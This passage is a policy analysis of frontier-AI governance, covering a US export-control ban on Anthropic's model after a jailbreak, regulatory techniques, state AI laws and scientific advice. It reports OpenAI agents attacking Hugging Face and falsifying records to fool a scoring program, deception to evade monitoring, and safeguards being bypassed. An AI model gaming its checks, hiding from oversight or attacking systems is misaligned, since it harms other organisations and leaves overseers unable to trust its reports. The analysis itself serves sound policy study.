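Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main law for controlling technology with both civilian and military uses. Lawyers have identified three powers under the act and its regulations that are relevant to the letter, and each is open to dispute.

| Power | Usual use | What Commerce did with it | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence | Sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers | Required a licence for every foreign national in the world | Far broader than earlier letters |
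| Control of emerging technologies essential to national security | None before June, according to an expert whom Reuters consulted | Applied it to two AI models | Congress attached a process of consultation and public notice |
| The deemed-export rule | A foreign engineer working in an American laboratory | Covered foreigners who use a model in the United States | Users get answers without getting the technology |

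The deemed-export rule applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. A foreigner who studies the design files for a machine tool has received technology, while one who orders a part made on that machine has received only the part. The Harvard Law Review suggests, based on recent regulations, that letting someone use Fable is closer to the second case. Lawfare distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on dangerous content it produces, and on any access to it. Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect some of its foreign employees but not ordinary users.

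The government can answer that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, as Loveless notes. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* adds that Commerce has signalled for five years that it considers advanced AI within its powers. Officials could also argue that instructions for a cyberattack are technology, whoever or whatever writes them. They would then have to show that Fable gave foreigners controlled technology, which again depends on the unpublished evidence.

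The dispute over procedure is narrower. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision beforehand. He said that "is informed" letters don't need such a review (S&P Global, 2026). That explanation covers only the letters, and Lutnick had also invoked the power over emerging technologies. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and notice process that the act requires for that power.

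Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued the United States on 23 June. It uses Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm from the curbs was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that no law gave Commerce the power to impose them. It cited the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on that doctrine in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

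Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, ending the harm the company wanted a court to stop. A judge may therefore find nothing left to decide, although American courts sometimes hear such cases if the government could easily repeat what it did. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter won't know whether it has to obey.

### Speed, proportion, proof and accountability

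Officials issued the ban about a day after hearing about Amazon's findings, and users lost access within five hours of the letter's arrival. This speed depended on Anthropic being an American company that ran the models on its own servers and chose to obey. The letter would have achieved little if the weights had already been on the internet.

The government took 18 days to lift the controls. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria would end the restrictions and who in the administration would decide, which suggests that nobody outside the administration knew. The government seems to have had no deadline comparable to Anthropic's deadline to comply, which was roughly 90 minutes according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

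The order also fitted the danger poorly. Amazon's technique would have worked for an American criminal as well as for a Russian officer, yet the letter restricted only foreigners, whether from allied or hostile countries. The ban included Mythos, although Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable, so the organisations that Anthropic had chosen to defend important software lost one of their best tools. A requirement to fix the flaw and monitor for abuse, which Rasser recommends for a narrow jailbreak, would have been a milder first step.

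A temporary ban can be proportionate when it prevents permanent harm. Losing an AI model for two and a half weeks hurt Legion, but a successful attack on a power grid would be much worse. Whether the ban was proportionate depends on how likely such an attack was. The public has only the word of officials and the restricted company for that. Officials kept the evidence secret even after they had acted, when an independent expert could have checked it without delaying anything.

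Congress got some answers at the House hearing, reported on 17 July, but the ban had already ended and the answers didn't include the evidence. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jassy had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler declined to confirm it, but said of the decision, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

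Critics also suspect that the export controls on Anthropic were retaliation for an earlier dispute. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that applying export controls selectively to a disfavoured firm, with no published criteria or notice, discredits the controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) finds it unclear why Commerce singled out Anthropic, and suggests that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. Neither paper shows that the motive was retaliation. With only one case, we can't tell whether officials would have responded to the jailbreak in the same way at a company they liked.

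When the ban came, ten days after the executive order, the agencies still had seven weeks to design the review and the NSA's process had not had a chance to work. Rasser therefore goes too far in concluding from the timing that the voluntary approach had failed "on its own terms". Anthropic had gone through an informal version of the review by testing Fable with the government before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved its release. The dispute still arose three days later.

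The episode is limited evidence about intelligence agencies. Commerce, a trade department, used a security law, and the NSA, if the press summary is right, checked another company's finding. The NSA might run its own review more carefully, or more secretively. The episode also doesn't show how officials would handle a model that helps people make pathogens, where publishing the evidence would be more dangerous.

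The use of security powers changed what "voluntary" means. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Lutnick announced that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", CyberScoop reports. Only four weeks earlier, Trump had ruled out a compulsory approval scheme under the order. After June, developers may treat the NSA's review as compulsory, even though it has none of the published standards or rights of appeal that usually come with a licence.

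### The accord and the autumn task forces

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It falls between self-regulation and industry certification, the two models that Mitch and colleagues rated lowest for RAND. The outside auditor is the most useful part, provided it can publish its findings.

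Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton, his intelligence chief. Its report is due around 1 February 2027 if its 120-day deadline runs from the announcement. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence Force* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a coordinating body that answers to Trump and his chief of staff. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, a wider range than security bodies usually consult.

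The Associated Press's list of members (which may be incomplete) includes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, but nobody from the Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and the export bureau. According to Rasser, Michael has publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". These remarks don't disqualify him from giving advice, but they make it harder for the force to persuade Anthropic to trust its judgement.

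Trump wants the force to keep America ahead in "super intelligence", his name for AI, and to protect the interests of all Americans. Clayton argues that the lead itself offers protection, which would mean that these aims support each other, but the June ban makes that harder to judge. During the ban, the administration kept one of the country's most capable models from almost everyone for over two weeks, so it was evidently willing to give up some advantage for security. Rasser thinks such interruptions push customers towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. If he is right, the country could lose part of its lead without getting safer.

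The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, on the basis of a memorandum dated 13 October. National Law Review (2026) reports that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend which offences to pursue first, develop guidance on prosecutions and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's force. Prosecutors should, at its request, notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. They don't appear to need its approval, but notifying it could slow investigations, and the arrangement gives companies' lawyers another office to lobby.

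The memorandum describes the danger as misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The June executive order likewise told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Both fit a case in which a criminal uses an AI agent to rob a bank, but they fit the attack on Hugging Face badly because no person had told the agents to break in.

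The task force will also absorb an earlier one, which the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws in court. It will therefore coordinate both prosecutions of people who misuse AI and lawsuits against states that regulate AI developers. It is also supposed to advise on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

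## How can regulation work when safety standards are hard to write?

The officials who took Fable 5 offline in June had no published standard to apply. A regulator normally writes the rule first and then checks companies against it, so companies know what they have to do and can go to court if the regulator gets it wrong. With frontier AI, writing the rule is hard because experts don't agree on how to tell whether a model is safe enough to release. Regulators of food, chemicals and aircraft have dealt with versions of this problem for decades.

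### What a regulator needs

Any regulation needs a legal mandate, a standard that someone can check, access to information inside companies, and sanctions, as do the security rules that Mitch and colleagues studied for RAND. An American meat case shows how a gap in one can make the others ineffective. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture limited how often a plant's ground beef could test positive for salmonella. Supreme Beef, a Texas processor, failed three rounds of tests, and the department moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. The department had a clear standard, staff in the building and a severe penalty, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the law didn't let it judge a plant this way, partly because the bacteria could have arrived with the meat.

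For frontier AI, a standard that someone can check is the scarcest of the four. Regulatory techniques differ in how much knowledge they require to work. Suppose, for example, that a developer has finished a model that beats most virologists on written questions. The developer doesn't know whether the model would help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and it wants to release the model next month.

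### Rules about methods and rules about results

A prescriptive rule tells companies which method to use. It works if the regulator knows a good method that will stay good. For the virology model, a regulator could order developers to remove certain research papers from the training data, or to run a particular kind of filter on every answer. Removing the papers might make the model worse at vaccine research. The filter rule would fix in law the design that experts preferred when the rule was written, whereas Anthropic replaced its own filter within weeks in June. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that companies also have less reason to look for a better method once the law requires a specific one.

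A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company, as with a limit on factory emissions. The regulator doesn't have to know how to meet the limit but must be able to measure the result. Nobody can measure an epidemic that a safeguard prevented, so the regulator would need a measurable substitute, such as requiring the model to refuse 99% of a bank of dangerous questions. If the questions were public, a developer could train its model to pass. Even a model that refused 99% without such training might not stop someone persistent. If each reworded question had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

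### Making companies plan

Coglianese and Lazer studied a third technique, which they call management-based regulation. The regulator requires each company to find its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, and keep records.

American meat inspection moved in this direction in 1996. Inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which don't reveal bacteria. Under the newer system, a processor maps every stage of production and identifies the points where it can control a hazard, such as a cooking step. It sets a limit for each point, monitors whether the limit is met, and decides in advance what to do if it isn't. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the plant doesn't need its plan approved beforehand.

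According to Coglianese and Lazer, the choice of regulatory technique depends on how easily the government can measure results and how much the regulated companies differ from one another and change over time.

| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Results easy to measure** | Prescriptive rules or performance standards | Performance standards |
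| **Results hard to measure** | Prescriptive rules | Management-based regulation |

Frontier AI belongs in the bottom right because its technology changes within months and catastrophes are too rare to count, although the few leading developers resemble one another at any given time.

The developer of the virology model would list the ways a user might get dangerous help, then choose its control points: the training data, the model's refusals, the filter, checks on who gets a version with fewer safeguards, and account monitoring. It would set a limit for each, such as the share of test attacks that the filter may miss, and say what it would do if the filter missed more. An inspector would have to recognise a bad plan but wouldn't need to know which filter is best. Coglianese and Lazer concede that people disagree about what good management is.

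The details of planning duties matter a great deal. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to follow the plans or show them to the public. Federal and state inspectors can arrive unannounced at a chemical plant and check whether it follows its own accident plan. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think such approaches deserve more use but are too unreliable to be the main tool of environmental protection. Environmental regulators have better alternatives than AI regulators do, because pollution is often measurable. Even so, Coglianese and Nash's view is a reason to expect only modest results from planning duties for AI.

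The technique also relies on companies knowing more than the government, but in July OpenAI's own responders didn't understand the message board its agents were using. A planning duty might still have helped, since it forces a company to study hazards it would otherwise find too expensive to look for.

### Approval before release

Drug-style regulation requires an accepted method of proof, such as the controlled trial. It also requires a defined use, because the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose. General-purpose AI models lack both an accepted method of proof and a defined use.

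A regulator could ask a narrower question, such as whether beginners do better in the laboratory with the model than without it, but answering it would take a lot of work. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited for their 2025 wet-lab trial, in which the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. The result would also apply to only one version of the model, and developers keep changing their models, whereas a drug remains the same molecule after approval.

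So the regulator would probably have no good evidence about the virology model next month, and the model could be released only if it didn't need approval. Requiring approval doesn't resolve the uncertainty, but it puts the burden of it on the developer rather than the public. That is easier to defend for a model that might start an epidemic than for one that might write bad contracts.

### Safety cases

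A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", and the scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a regulator or a company board decides. The reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe.

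In their illustration, a risk is unacceptable if a model has at least a one in ten million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A record of safe operation can't realistically show that a model meets this objective. After *n* years without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, so getting below one in ten million would take about 30 million years. The developer therefore has to argue from what the model can do. The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to use it that way. Experts list the abilities that would matter, and tests show that the model lacks them. Buhl and colleagues add a margin for improvements after release, and a developer that uses up the margin has to write a new case.

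An inability argument would be weak for the virology model, which already does so well on written questions. The wet-lab trial wouldn't make the argument strong enough, because it was too small to rule out that the model gives considerable help. The developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards will hold. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

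Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had discredited simple design rules. There is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do, and critics say they can give false assurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. A reviewer who knows less than the developer and wants an AI model released could easily make the same mistake.

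### Disclosure, audits and incident reports

Disclosure requires the least work from the regulator, who mainly has to check that a document exists. Researchers, journalists and customers judge what it says. The developer of the virology model would publish its test results and describe its safeguards, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders might notice that the tests were weak, but they couldn't repeat them without access to the model.

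An auditor compares a company's claims with its records. Financial auditors can do this because accounting rules specify what the accounts should look like. Without such rules, an auditor of an AI company could confirm that the company's filter ran on every answer and that its tests used the version on sale, but couldn't judge whether the filter was good enough.

Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident and someone to notice when one happens. It is most informative when it covers near misses. For the virology model, a useful report would describe a user who spent weeks assembling instructions before the developer closed the account. If the law counted only injuries, the first report would come only after people had fallen ill, and doctors might not connect the illnesses to a model.

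### Liability

Liability requires almost no foresight from the government, because developers weigh the risks themselves, knowing that a court may make them pay. After an epidemic, however, victims would have to prove that the model made the difference, rather than a textbook or a video. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth 500 billion dollars might cause 5 trillion dollars of damage, the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to consider only a tenth of the harm. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the rest, but to set a price, insurers would need to estimate the same unknown probability of a catastrophe.

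### When a stand-in stops working

Legislators can't measure danger directly, so they use a proxy, most often the computing power used in training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when a rule's proxy stops serving its purpose. The name comes from AI research, where a program may do what its designers measured instead of what they wanted, as the boat-racing program did when it circled to collect targets. Companies and governments can likewise do what a law measures instead of what it was meant to achieve.

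A badly specified rule can cover too little or too much. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never technically "in orbit". Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

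The closest precedent for AI is the American export limit on supercomputers, meant to keep them from countries that might use them to design weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine with a theoretical speed above 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, and officials kept raising the limit, which reached 85 billion in 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then, buyers could link cheap unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

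Computing thresholds for AI face the same pressure. According to the article, the cost of training a model to sort images with 93% accuracy fell from 1,000 dollars in 2017 to 5 dollars in 2021. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 could be matched in 2029 by one that needed about 1.25 × 10^25, which would fall outside California's law. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would bring a larger number of harmless models above the threshold.

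Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, answer that a threshold should only be a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and that there must be a way to update it. That is a reasonable defence as long as the scrutiny looks at what a model can do. *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that many serious harms, including bias and disinformation, come from models far below the thresholds. Those harms are real, but a law on catastrophic risk isn't designed for them. The essay's other objection, that thresholds will push companies towards efficient but less transparent models, is harder to dismiss.

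*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the proxy it relies on still serves that purpose, and giving agencies the power to change the proxy quickly, though it notes that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality.

### What the laws require

Europe and three American states have chosen mostly management-based rules, with disclosure and incident reports attached.

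The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also apply this label to models below that threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold without new legislation. Providers have to test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it define in advance which risks they won't accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in another way that it complies. Models don't need the AI Office's approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

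California's SB 53 makes large developers write, publish and follow a safety framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Goodwin explains that large developers must also publish, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and any role outsiders played. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That provision matters because the main model in the July incident was never for sale.

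The design unintentionally gives developers a reason to promise little, because a developer that keeps a weak promise complies, while one that falls short of an ambitious promise may have to pay a penalty. Publishing the promises is supposed to counter this, since weak promises look bad next to a rival's stronger ones.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred that version, but later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

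| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26, with the main duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Much as in California |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
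| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a company with 20 billion dollars in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty is 600 million dollars, 600 times California's penalty for a single violation.

Illinois has enacted SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two state laws as a system of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and says a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks.

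### What anyone has enforced

The July attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The reason is the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in July. The statute also has a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

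The July agents falsified records to fool a scoring program. ExploitGym was designed to test break-ins, so the exception for tests arguably doesn't apply. Whether the risk had materially increased is a matter of judgement, and the state seems to have judged that it hadn't. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible because minor reports could overwhelm a small office, but hundreds of agents attacking another company is the kind of near miss that a reporting law should cover. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to publish them.

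Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. An auditor might have asked why monitoring wasn't running on the tests, though a yearly audit could also have missed it.

California then turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety and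 calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

Bonta is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, along with monitoring and secure test environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions SB 53 as a ground for the suit, but it could still come up because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws.

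So the first big enforcement case relies on liability, which doesn't require a standard written in advance. If Bonta wins, a judge will have to decide what safeguards are adequate for testing AI agents, and will in effect set the missing standard for one company, perhaps years after the event.

European enforcement has barely had time to start. The Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before it can impose a fine, so a fine within the first few months would be surprising. The Act may also cover only part of the July incident, because its duties apply to models on the European market. That probably includes GPT-5.6 Sol but perhaps not the research model that most of the agents ran on.

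Two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for further legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) lists safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have had far longer than AI regulators to write standards, but they still rely on companies to check much of their own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

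The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. Boeing first described a mild version that would act only at high speed. The company later gave the software about four times as much control over the tail and let it act at low speed, but key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

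FAA rules already required that no single failure could cause a catastrophe. MCAS relied on one sensor, but Boeing rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing hadn't told the FAA. The standard was good, but applying it depended on Boeing's judgement of its own system.

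In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157.

Defenders of delegation can point out that under this system, large American airlines flew from early 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident. The FAA could never hire enough engineers to check everything. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but gave the FAA a say over which of the manufacturers' employees act for it and required manufacturers to disclose changes to safety-critical systems.

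The FAA had a mandate, detailed standards, inspectors and the power to ground aircraft, but it failed because it lacked the right information and was slow to act on what it had. California's Office of Emergency Services is in a weaker position, since it receives summaries that developers write about themselves and has no technical standards to compare them with. A planning rule for AI would need to require developers to tell the regulator when a system changes and protect engineers who disagree with their managers, as Congress did for Boeing. SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers whose job is to handle serious safety risks. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who noticed the agents' message board might not be covered.

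### Objections and replies

AI changes faster than legislatures act, so rules quickly become outdated. Management-based rules are less affected because companies rewrite their own plans, but thresholds and definitions still go out of date. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53, which the legislature then has to pass, and Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the law as hard to update. Agencies with more freedom to change rules can be slow too. After the Commerce Department restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified chips that complied, and the department took a year to close the gap.

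Companies also know much more about their models than any regulator does, so a common proposal is that they should carry the burden of proof, as they do with safety cases and drug approval. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, instead presents SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, government bodies verify the claims, and later laws build on what everyone learns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had proposed this approach before the bill passed.

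So far, California has done more trusting than verifying. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed. The small pool of experts adds to the risk. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the Office of Emergency Services. Nothing suggests that this affected their advice, and an agency that refused to hire anyone with industry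 ties would have even less expertise. Public rules and decisions make capture easier to spot, and so do courts and state attorneys general, because they don't depend on the regulator. The June episode suggests that security officials face a similar risk, since the evidence against Anthropic came from a competitor.

Finally, critics say regulation slows innovation. This is a strong objection to prior approval, which would delay every model to catch the few dangerous ones, but a much weaker one to disclosure. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to write a safety framework, and small developers are exempt from most of SB 53. It is less clear whether such light rules have any effect. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) suggests using constraints across the whole system around general-purpose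 AI. For the virology model, that could mean making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and customers. Such a rule wouldn't delay the model's release, and a regulator could write it without knowing exactly how much the model helps.

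## What can scientific advice do about frontier AI risks?

Most rules on frontier AI depend on facts that regulators lack, and governments can ask scientists for advice. Scientific advisers tell officials what researchers know, how sure they are, and sometimes what each option would achieve, but they can't license a model or fine its developer. Their influence depends on how they reach an answer and on what officials are required to do with it.

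### Four ways to get an answer

Suppose a health minister wants to know whether current models help beginners make dangerous viruses. She could wait for a large assessment of published evidence. Its authors would collect the studies, including the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, judge their quality and write a draft. They would then revise it after other experts comment and state their confidence. After about a year, the minister would learn what researchers think about models in general.

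A standing panel is faster because its members are already appointed. When officials send a question to the JCVI, Britain's standing vaccine committee, a subgroup studies the evidence, which can include unpublished company data. The full committee then agrees on its advice, within weeks if necessary.

The minister could instead ask a committee to review one particular model. The members would read the developer's file, question its staff, and vote on whether to release the model and on what conditions. Their answer would be precise, but she would learn little from it about the next model.

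A legislature can also attach a legal consequence to a panel's warning. In Canada, a scientific committee assesses whether a species is in danger of extinction. The environment minister must publish a response within 90 days. If the cabinet makes no decision within nine months of receiving the assessment, the minister must list the species for protection as the committee advised.

### What role should an adviser play?

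In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles for scientists. If testers found that a new model gives good advice on growing a virus, a pure scientist would publish the result and leave officials to find it. A science arbiter would answer officials' factual questions, such as whether the model is more useful than a search engine. An issue advocate would argue for one course, perhaps blocking the release. An honest broker would lay out the options, such as full release, release with a filter, access for verified biologists only or a three-month delay, and explain the probable benefits and drawbacks of each.

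Pielke thinks the right role for scientists depends on how far people agree about what they want and how uncertain the facts are. People in a hall with a tornado approaching all want to survive, so a forecaster only needs to tell them where it is heading. But no measurement will settle an argument about abortion, because people's values conflict. When values conflict or uncertainty is high, Pielke wants scientists either to argue openly for a policy or to act as brokers. He worries most about "stealth" advocates, who present their own preference as if the science required it.

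People's values conflict over frontier AI and the evidence is highly uncertain, so it is hard for an adviser to be a neutral arbiter. One adviser could tell the minister that the wet-lab trial found no significant help. Another could tell her that the trial couldn't rule out more than a doubling of success. Both would be right, but she would probably favour a different policy after each meeting. An honest broker would give her both statements and the options that suit each. Even then, the broker has to choose which options to include, and leaving out "don't build models like this" would make part of the decision for her.

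Peter Haas, also an American political scientist, asked why governments that disagree sometimes adopt the same policy. In a 1992 article he pointed to "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Officials who face a problem they don't understand turn to these experts, some of whom then take jobs in ministries and change what their governments want. Haas had seen this in the 1970s, when Mediterranean countries agreed to reduce pollution of the sea. Algeria was hostile at first but became a supporter after marine scientists gained influence in its government.

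AI researchers fit this description only partly. They read the same studies, but Bengio and Hinton believe that capable systems could escape human control, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption and ordinary defences to prevent a catastrophe. These are different beliefs about causes, and researchers have not agreed on a test to decide between them. A government that consults only one camp may mistake that camp's view for the view of the whole field.

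Many of the experts also depend on the industry they would be advising on. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Proposals for independent advice also come partly from company staff. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the climate panel, and warned that it would struggle with limited research and political pressure. Three of the eleven writers worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another did contract work for OpenAI.

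This doesn't make their proposal wrong. Dependence on AI companies can distort advice in either direction. A company's employee may play down a danger that could delay a product, or exaggerate an ability that will impress investors. Academics may need a company's goodwill to get access to its models. As with regulators, excluding everyone with such ties would deprive a panel of expertise. But the panel can at least disclose the ties and show which evidence came from companies, so that readers can discount it.

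### The International AI Safety Report

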